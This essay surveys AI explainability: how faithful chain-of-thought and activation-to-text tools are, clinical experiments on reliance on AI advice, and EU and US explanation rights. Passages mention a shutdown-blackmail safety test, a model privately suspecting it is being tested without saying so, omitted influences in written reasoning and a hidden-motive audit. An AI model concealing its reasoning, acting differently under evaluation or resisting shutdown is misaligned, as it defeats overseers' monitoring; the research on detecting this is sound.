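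To see what such rates would mean in a clinic, suppose a model reads referral letters along with test results. It agrees with the diagnosis suggested in the letter in 1,000 cases, and in 200 of these it agrees because of the letter. If its reasoning mentions this influence a quarter of the time, it does so in 50 cases and leaves it out in 150. Clinicians would then see reasoning that cites only the test results in 950 cases, and in 150 of those, or 16%, the model's agreement depended on the letter. The chance was 20% before they read the reasoning, so reading it hardly helps them establish whether the model's opinion is independent of the referring doctor's.

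In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton and colleagues tested a language model's explanations of its answers to medical questions. They had a second model alter one fact at a time in a patient's description, such as a symptom or a test result, and measured how much each change affected the answer. They then compared these effects with how important the explanations implied each fact was. On some questions, the explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer. This design suits medicine better than planted hints do, because it alters facts that a doctor would want considered.

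These tests mostly concern influences that a model can absorb without writing anything down. When a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the model has to do some of its reasoning in the text. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models in this situation struggled to hide what they were doing from someone reading that text. But fewer problems now require written steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Findings from 2023 and 2025 may therefore understate how much current models leave out.

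### Translating a model's internal activity into text

If the written reasoning is incomplete, researchers can look at the numbers inside the model, called activations. For several years, much of this research aimed to explain fully how networks work. In 2023, researchers found that certain combinations of neurons seemed to represent particular concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how hope for a full explanation faded over the next two years. Different teams mapped these combinations in the same model and got conflicting results. A combination labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no clear connection to religion. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

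In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards problems with measurable results. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic a year later, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

Anthropic's main new tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), translates activations into ordinary sentences. It uses three copies of a language model. Researchers take an activation from the first copy, which they leave unchanged. They train the second copy to describe the activation in words and the third to reconstruct it from that description alone. They train these two copies together, giving a higher score the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation.

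The descriptions have revealed things that the written reasoning did not. In one safety test, Claude could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions showed signs of such suspicion more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while explicit mentions stayed near zero in most. These signs appeared on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

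That contrast shows that the descriptions respond to something real, but it is less clear what. The copy that writes the description is itself a language model, and it may infer from an activation that the text looks like a test, even if no such idea affected what the original model did. For this sort of reason, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) checked their case studies with other methods in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. It rewards descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt, and a false phrase can help with that if it reliably accompanies a certain pattern of numbers.

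Some descriptions contain false phrases. One referred to the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions rather than rely on single claims. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it produces hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation.

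In another test, researchers gave a model a hidden motive and had an automated auditor look for it. The auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% of the time with other tools. That is a large improvement for a researcher who can investigate many times, but a hospital that wanted to know why a model recommended a drug for one patient would still not get the answer in most cases.

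Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a readout that needs less compute, an improved "lens" that more reliably picks out the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, though they present the result as preliminary.

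There is also new optimism about complete accounts of how models work. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important finding but doubts that it means interpretability will soon be solved. Even if the estimate is right, a list of what each part generally does would not yet explain why the parts together produced a particular diagnosis.

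### When an explanation has to be faithful

Whether it matters that an explanation is unfaithful depends on what someone wants to conclude from the explanation. A developer who uses a heat map to check whether an X-ray program relies on the corner marker could approve a faulty program if the heat map is unfaithful. The developer is drawing a conclusion about the program, as are an investigator looking for the cause of a fatal error, a clinician who uses today's explanation to predict how the program will treat tomorrow's patient, and April, who wants to know whether her race counted against her.

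People in these positions are better served by experiments on the system than by an untested explanation. April's lawyer could have the hiring system rerun on April's application with only the indications of race changed. If the result changes, race made a difference, regardless of the system's explanation. If it doesn't, race might still have affected the result through something correlated with it, such as April's postcode, so the lawyer would need to vary that too.

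A person who wants to change an outcome needs a narrower explanation. Freiesleben and König point out that an explanation meant to help a rejected applicant get accepted should leave out age, because applicants can't change it, while one meant to help them challenge the decision may need to include it. Sam, who wants a loan, needs to know only which changes would reliably get him accepted. The bank's advice must still be true of the model, and the bank can test it by running the model on the changed application before advising him.

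Clinicians deciding how to treat a patient are often drawing a conclusion about the patient, and an unfaithful explanation can be good enough for that purpose, as Hatherley and colleagues argue. If a language model advises against a drug and cites poor kidney function, the clinician can check the latest kidney test and the drug's dosing guidance, even if kidney function wasn't what led to the model's advice. This check could miss a second illness that would make the drug worth the risk, but if the model hadn't taken that illness into account, a faithful account of its reasoning wouldn't reveal it either.

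A patient at home who reads the same advice may not have the test result or know what it means. It then makes sense to check how often the model's advice has been right for similar patients, or to ask a pharmacist.

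## Do explanations help people rely on AI correctly?

A clinician who reads that a drug is unsuitable because of poor kidney function might check the kidney test, or might find the explanation convincing and not check. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines utility as how much an explanation helps users achieve a goal, such as deciding when to follow a system. Utility is separate from faithfulness and plausibility, and only experiments with people can measure it.

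In several medical experiments, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow an AI's advice, which helps when the advice is right. There is little evidence that explanations help clinicians notice when the advice is wrong.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

An experiment needs at least three conditions: people decide alone, with the system's output, and with the output plus an explanation. Only the difference between the last two shows what the explanation adds. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. Accuracy rose 5.2 points with the prediction, and the further 0.8 points with the saliency map were not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only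 condition, the whole six-point gain could have been attributed to the saliency maps.

Many studies don't test how people perform with an AI's prediction but no explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's prediction and its SHAP scores. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but without a test of the prediction alone, nobody can tell how much the SHAP scores contributed.

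Researchers also need to report results separately for right and wrong outputs, because average accuracy can hide overreliance. Suppose a program judges whether patients have pneumonia and is right about 90 of 100 X-rays. Clinicians who see only its output follow it on 80% of the X-rays where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. With an explanation, they follow it on 90% and 60% respectively. Because the question is yes or no, overruling a wrong output gives the right answer, so correct decisions rise from 78 to 85 even though overreliance goes up by half. At a hospital where the program is right about only 50 of 100 X-rays, the same behaviour would lower the number of correct decisions from 70 to 65.

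In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that separate these effects. People answer first, see the system's output, and then answer again:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the system's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the system was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the system was wrong.

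An ideal user would score 100% on both measures. Many medical experiments measure only how often the user's final decision matches the AI's output. This is less informative because it also counts a radiologist who would have reached the same diagnosis alone as following the system.

Some experiments cannot detect overreliance. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians only correct advice and counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with it, so a physician who accepted all the advice without checking it would have scored 100%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges the same limitation.

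### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Another common approach is to ask people how much they trust a system. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations went with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the seven, about 70% of the pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. This increase is good only if the system deserved more trust than they had given it before.

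In a 2024 experiment, Chanda and colleagues asked 116 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI diagnosis, and then with an added explanation that pointed out features dermatologists use. Compared with the AI diagnosis alone, the explanations raised the dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Higher trust ratings are therefore poor evidence that the explanations reduce mistakes.

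### Language models that explain diagnoses to radiologists

The newest large experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), tested written explanations with 101 US radiologists who had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

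Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists working alone, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 5.3 to 19.2. They also scored 7.2 points higher than radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis, but the true benefit could be negligible because the interval was 0.3 to 14.2. Neither the plain diagnosis (5.0 points, −1.8 to 11.8) nor the list (2.5 points, −4.0 to 9.0) was clearly better than no help. The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a survey would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

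Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their data on how often radiologists followed GPT-4 support this only in part. The ranges below reflect whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct:

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
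| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists overrelied on the AI far less when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave the list, but about as much as when it gave the plain diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis was that radiologists accepted more of the right answers. They accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), so they do not seem to have decided by judging the reasoning.

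Part of the advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often, since asking a model to reason step by step can change its answer. In this format it was right about 80% of the cases, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. The difference from the plain diagnosis is one patient in 20. If the radiologists would always have missed that patient without correct advice, and 90% of them followed the advice when they had it, this difference would account for 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage.

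The researchers tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the plain diagnosis (1.1 to 2.5). When they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Radiologists were then right 94.0% of the time with it, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis. The two results do not contradict each other, because this restriction also discards the cases on which the formats had most room to differ. Whether the explanation itself helps remains uncertain.

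It is also unclear why the list did so badly. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other diseases. That would be worrying, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong for seven patients in the list format and four in the step-by-step format, so the figures for wrong diagnoses come from very small and partly different groups of patients.

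### Heat maps and marks on X-rays

Earlier experiments mostly used pictures. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 US radiologists to decide whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. All saw a score from an AI program, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment measures the effect of adding the heat map, but not whether the program itself helped.

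Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on films with and without lesions, was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them, a gain of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Both groups took just over ten seconds per film.

The separate figures for right and wrong outputs are less encouraging. With heat maps, radiologists followed 82.1% of the program's right outputs, up from 72.4%, but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong ones, down from 57.7%. The program was right about 45 of the 50 films, so with heat maps each radiologist made about 4.4 more correct decisions where the program was right and about 0.3 fewer where it was wrong. With only five wrong outputs, the decline could easily be chance, but the result does not support the hope that heat maps help radiologists catch a program's errors.

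Another experiment, run in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. The 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with simulated advice that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison X-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison X-rays, and this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

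Physicians also accepted advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Yet they found no clear effect of the type of explanation on how useful the physicians thought the advice was.

These designs include ordinary errors, which tend to be few and varied. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) studied systematic errors. The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three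 with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

| Condition | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

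The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by much more than the standard model raised it. Heat maps reduced that loss by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have recovered a good part of it or made it slightly worse. Even with heat maps, clinicians using the biased model were clearly less accurate than clinicians without AI.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's University of Michigan account of the experiment, describes one of the biases. A model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. In the terms used earlier, such a heat map was faithful enough to reveal the fault. To benefit from it, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, realise that bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age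 as a shortcut. Few people would do this during a diagnosis, especially if they expect heat maps to be a little imprecise.

### Why people follow the wrong outputs

People outside medicine have similar difficulties. Buijsman argues that a system's accuracy does not guarantee good outcomes, citing an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues asked people whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants answered, saw the output of a program that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answers. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman reports that accuracy was 55.5% without AI and 53.9% with it, and attributes the lack of improvement to this reluctance to switch.

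Reluctance alone cannot explain why accuracy stayed level. The program was right 30.5 points more often than the participants, so someone who switched at random in 28% of disagreements should gain 28% of that difference, or about 8.5 points. Either people switched mostly in the wrong cases, or the two figures come from groups that differed to begin with.

People also adjust their reliance on a system too little when they learn how accurate it is. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. Seeing how the model performed had a larger effect, but people who saw it get only 55% right still agreed with it about three-quarters of the time.

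A more accurate AI can even make the final decisions worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters using a program that was 85% accurate did worse overall than those using one that was 75% accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate program spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the available information. The better program apparently led them to stop contributing what they knew.

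It is reasonable to put somewhat less effort into checking a more accurate program. If *c* is the effort of checking an output, *q* the probability that the output is wrong, and *L* the loss from following a wrong one, in the same units as *c*, then a check that always finds the error is worthwhile when *c* < *qL*. Raising a program's accuracy from 75% to 85% lowers *q* from 0.25 to 0.15, which reduces the value of each check by 40%. The recruiters cut their effort so much that the program's higher accuracy did not make up for it.

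An explanation can change this calculation by lowering *c*. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They varied how hard the mazes were, how hard the explanations were to use, and how much a right answer paid. Explanations made little difference to overreliance on easy mazes, where people could check the answer without help. On hard mazes, a highlighted route made checking much easier than solving the maze, and people followed fewer wrong answers. On this account, people who ignore an explanation may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that reading it would take more effort than it saved.

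### Explanations and the evidence behind them

Evidence may help people check an AI system's answer more than an explanation does. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people without special expertise to judge eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system called each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its answers were wrong. Participants could use its answer or choose to do more research, and everyone could click to read the two documents the system had based its answer on.

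The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of text. One explained the answer, another explained why the system was certain or uncertain, and the third merely restated the answer and the percentage:

| Text | Used a right answer | Used a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the answer | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

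People in all three groups distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and the small differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Unlike in some earlier experiments, the explanations did not cause detectable overreliance.

The explanations did change how people worked. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. The explanations seem to have replaced some reading without making decisions noticeably better or worse. That could help someone with hundreds of claims to check. It could also be a risk if the system's summary of the evidence were wrong in ways readers could not notice, since fewer of them would look at the original documents.

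Warren and colleagues credit access to the evidence for the good results. This is plausible, because participants cited the evidence most often as the basis for their decisions. But every participant had access to it, so there was no comparison group without it. Convenience probably mattered too. In earlier studies where people had to follow links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% did so, whereas in this experiment all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document.

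Evidence can mislead as well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics in a document as a sign of quality and sided with the system. People who trusted the system more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. These correlations were small but concerning, because people who trust a system too much have the greatest need to check its answers.

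### Looking for an explanation after a disagreement

Staff at a South Carolina HIV clinic wanted explanations from an AI system mainly when its estimate differed from their own. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, about a mock-up of a system that estimates the risk that a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. LIME supplied a list of factors behind the estimate. One participant said they would open the explanation if the system called a patient high-risk and they disagreed, but probably not if they agreed.

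Reading explanations only when the clinician and the system disagree saves time and directs attention to cases where at least one of them is wrong. But it misses the errors they share. In the earlier example of a radiologist and a program reading 1,000 films, the two disagreed on 190, which included 70 of the program's 100 errors. A radiologist who read explanations only for those 190 films might catch the 70 errors, but would never look at the explanations for the other 30.

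Some of the clinic's staff wanted explanations for a different purpose, deciding what to do. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would fix that first. A LIME score cannot justify that choice, because it describes what raised the model's estimate, which may not be the main cause of the patient's risk. A patient without transport may be at risk mostly because of poverty, which a bus pass would not change.

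The findings indicate what clinicians expect to do rather than what they do. The mock-up showed three prepared patient cases with illustrative risk levels, not live predictions, and Wu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of anyone's decisions. Their account of disagreement also relies mainly on one clinician's remark. Still, the pattern makes sense given the effort checking takes, since disagreement suggests that an output is more likely than usual to be wrong.

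### Experts and lay users

Experiments have not consistently found that specialists benefit most from explanations, although the likelihood-ratio table given earlier suggests they should, because they can recognise a bad explanation. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, arrows on the film raised accuracy by 5.7 points among 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among 106 radiologists (p = 0.120). The paper's title reports a benefit for the non-specialists, but a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ. The radiologists also had little room to improve, since they were correct about 95% of the time with annotated AI advice.

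The result still has practical value, because physicians who are not radiologists often read X-rays at night, at weekends and in rural hospitals. With annotated advice labelled as coming from AI, they were right 86.8% of the time, close to the 88.0% that radiologists achieved with unannotated advice labelled as coming from a colleague. However, all of the advice was correct. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and arrows that help non-specialists find a real abnormality may also make them more likely to accept a false one.

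In the experiment with boxes and comparison films, the benefit of boxes depended on the physician's expertise and the confidence the AI tool displayed. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the tool displayed high confidence, and radiologists only if it displayed low confidence. Perhaps radiologists looked harder at the marked region when the tool displayed low confidence, while other physicians took high confidence as a reason to believe what they saw there. This is a guess about a complicated result, which other researchers should try to repeat.

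Senoner and colleagues compared experts with lay people more directly in a second task, spotting defects on circuit boards. Heat maps raised the balanced accuracy of 48 Siemens factory workers by 7.7 points (3.3 to 12.0), and that of lay people recruited online by 6.3 points (2.8 to 9.7). Lay people gained almost as much because the task needs little training once someone knows where to look. If a heat map highlights an empty socket, almost anyone can see that a component is missing.

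Experience can also reduce the benefit of AI. Dell'Acqua found that more experienced recruiters did better with the less accurate program and worse with the more accurate one, because they were less willing to simply follow it. To be useful, an explanation would have had to show them how accurate the program was.

Patients usually lack the knowledge to judge a diagnosis, but explanations may still help them. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, an experiment on how lay people understand radiology reports, found that when people had been wrong and the AI's prediction was also wrong, seeing the explanation for that prediction shifted their judgement towards the right answer. The explanation apparently gave them something to think about that the prediction alone did not.

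Patients also use AI to understand their doctors. In the interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients said that AI translated brief or technical explanations into language they could follow. They also trusted a doctor more when the AI's answer matched the doctor's. One patient had suspected a viral infection, but accepted that diet had caused the stomach pain after getting that explanation from both the doctor and the AI. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both relied on the patient's same incomplete account of the symptoms.

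### Do explanations help only when they make checking cheap?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. For example, solving a maze may take minutes, but a user can follow a route drawn through it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations describe which inputs mattered to a system and leave the user to work out the answer from scratch. Fok and Weld think this is why explanations have rarely made people and AI together more accurate than either alone.

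The circuit board experiment fits the hypothesis best. Factory workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the program's wrong outputs, compared with 86.4% for workers without them, and took no longer. They also followed more of the right outputs, 98.6% compared with 93.5%. Heat maps therefore improved both kinds of reliance, which no heat map in the medical experiments has clearly done. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps performed better than the program did alone.

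The failure of heat maps to protect clinicians from biased models also fits the hypothesis. A coloured patch over the bones showed them something about the model, but it did not help them establish whether the patient had pneumonia. They still had to weigh the symptoms, the blood tests and the X-ray. The hypothesis also accounts for much of the difference between the circuit-board and lung-lesion results, even though the same researchers used heat maps for both. A missing component is obvious once someone looks at the right spot, but a faint shadow on a lung may remain ambiguous however long a radiologist looks at it.

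The lung-lesion experiment fits this account less well. All the improvement came from films without lesions, where a heat map cannot prove that the film is clear because confirming that means searching the whole film. The radiologists may have been reassured when the map highlighted nothing convincing. This would have made them more accurate on average because the program was usually right, but it is hard to describe as checking the program's answers.

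Physicians who saw boxes on chest X-rays accepted advice faster, and when the advice was wrong, they were correct less than a quarter of the time. The boxes showed them exactly where to look, which should have made the advice easier to check. But an easy check is evidently not enough if people don't carry it out, or if the marked region looks abnormal for some other reason. The white patch caused by heart failure, for example, is really there, so a box around it would make a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia more convincing.

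It is less clear whether GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning fits the hypothesis. The reasoning averaged 189 words, and checking it meant comparing each statement with the images. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with it as with a plain diagnosis, as the hypothesis predicts for explanations that take a lot of work to check. But if some of their overall improvement came from the explanation, explanations can also help by persuading people to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected. Whether this persuasion is beneficial or harmful depends on how accurate the system is.

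The hypothesis therefore seems broadly right about how explanations can help people catch errors, but too narrow to cover every way they can improve decisions. It also needs a measure of how easy checking is that does not depend on whether the explanation helped. Otherwise, anyone could defend the hypothesis by claiming afterward that successful explanations made checking easy and unsuccessful ones did not. Researchers could give people answers that are right half the time, with and without explanations, tell them to verify each one, and record how long they take and how often they succeed. They could then test whether the explanations that did best also reduced overreliance among other people who were not told to check.

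## What laws and regulators require

Few laws require evidence that an explanation helps people catch mistakes. For medical AI, regulators mostly want evidence that a system is safe and accurate. Rights to an explanation mostly protect people who have been refused something, such as a loan or a job, and apply to clinical AI only in some cases.

| Rule | Who is owed what | What kind of account | Position in December 2026 |
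|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law | People subject to a fully automated decision: the procedure and principles applied to their data | Explanation of the output | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Hospitals and other users: instructions covering accuracy and limits | Mostly evidence about the system | Not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Staff who oversee a system: a design they can interpret and overrule | Mostly evidence about the system | Not yet applicable |
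| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by certain decisions: the AI's role and the decision's main elements | Explanation of the decision | Applicable, but perhaps not yet usable |
| US test for clinical software | Clinicians: the basis of a recommendation | Reasons for the recommendation | In force, as a condition for avoiding device regulation |
| US health-record rule | Clinical users: facts about a tool's development and testing | Evidence about the system | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed |
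| US credit law | Refused applicants: the principal reasons | Explanation of the decision | In force |
| UK regulator's guidance | Patients and others: six types of explanation | All three kinds | Guidance, not law |

### Automated decisions under European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the result, give their own view and have a human step in. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

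The organisation must tell people about such decisions when it collects their data, or within a month if the data came from elsewhere. People can also request the information later, and normally get an answer within a month. In each case the organisation must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in its preamble.

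In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions made about them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit, neither of which explained the refusal.

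An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the account. The Court of Justice ruled instead that CK is entitled to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, and the system's complexity does not excuse the agency from explaining. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result may be acceptable.

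The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. A sensible argument for refusing CK, written by a second model, would not be enough. But the ruling does not require the reasons to be good. If the agency had marked CK down for moving house twice in a year, it could meet its duty by telling her that, and that she would have passed with one move. Other rules, such as those on discrimination, govern whether moving house is a fair ground for refusing a phone contract.

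The ruling does less to help CK check what she is told. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Austria therefore cannot make a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. The procedure lets an independent body compare the explanation with the system, but only once there is a dispute. CK's case became a dispute because the explanation contradicted the refusal, and an unfaithful explanation that fitted the refusal would have been much harder to notice.

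In medicine, the main obstacle to a right to an explanation is that a clinician usually makes the final decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By the same logic, a hospital that almost always followed a program's ranking of patients might owe them an explanation even though a doctor signed each decision. This is an inference from a credit case, and it would not cover a radiologist who reads the film and weighs the program's output against other evidence.

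A separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Most duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which fall into two main groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does.

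Article 13 sets out what the developer (the "provider") must give the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer"). The system must allow deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it unsafe and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A hospital using the X-ray program, for example, should get information such as its 60% accuracy for patients scanned on a portable machine, compared with 95% for patients overall.

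The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to explain its outputs. That qualification suggests that lawmakers expected some systems to have no such capacity, so an opaque X-ray program with thorough documentation could probably comply. "Interpret" would then mean knowing what an output of 0.7 stands for and how far to rely on it, and would not require knowing which pixels produced it.

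Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Article sets no measurable threshold, such as a minimum share of wrong outputs that clinicians must catch. In the experiment with deliberately biased models, clinicians shown heat maps were clearly less accurate than they were without AI. A developer could supply the same heat maps as an oversight tool, and a regulator would need a similar experiment to discover that they did not work.

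Neither Article gives patients anything directly, and neither applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products under Annex I. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

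Until then, the main law that applies to the X-ray program's developer in Europe is the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires clinical evidence and instructions for use but not an explanation of each output.

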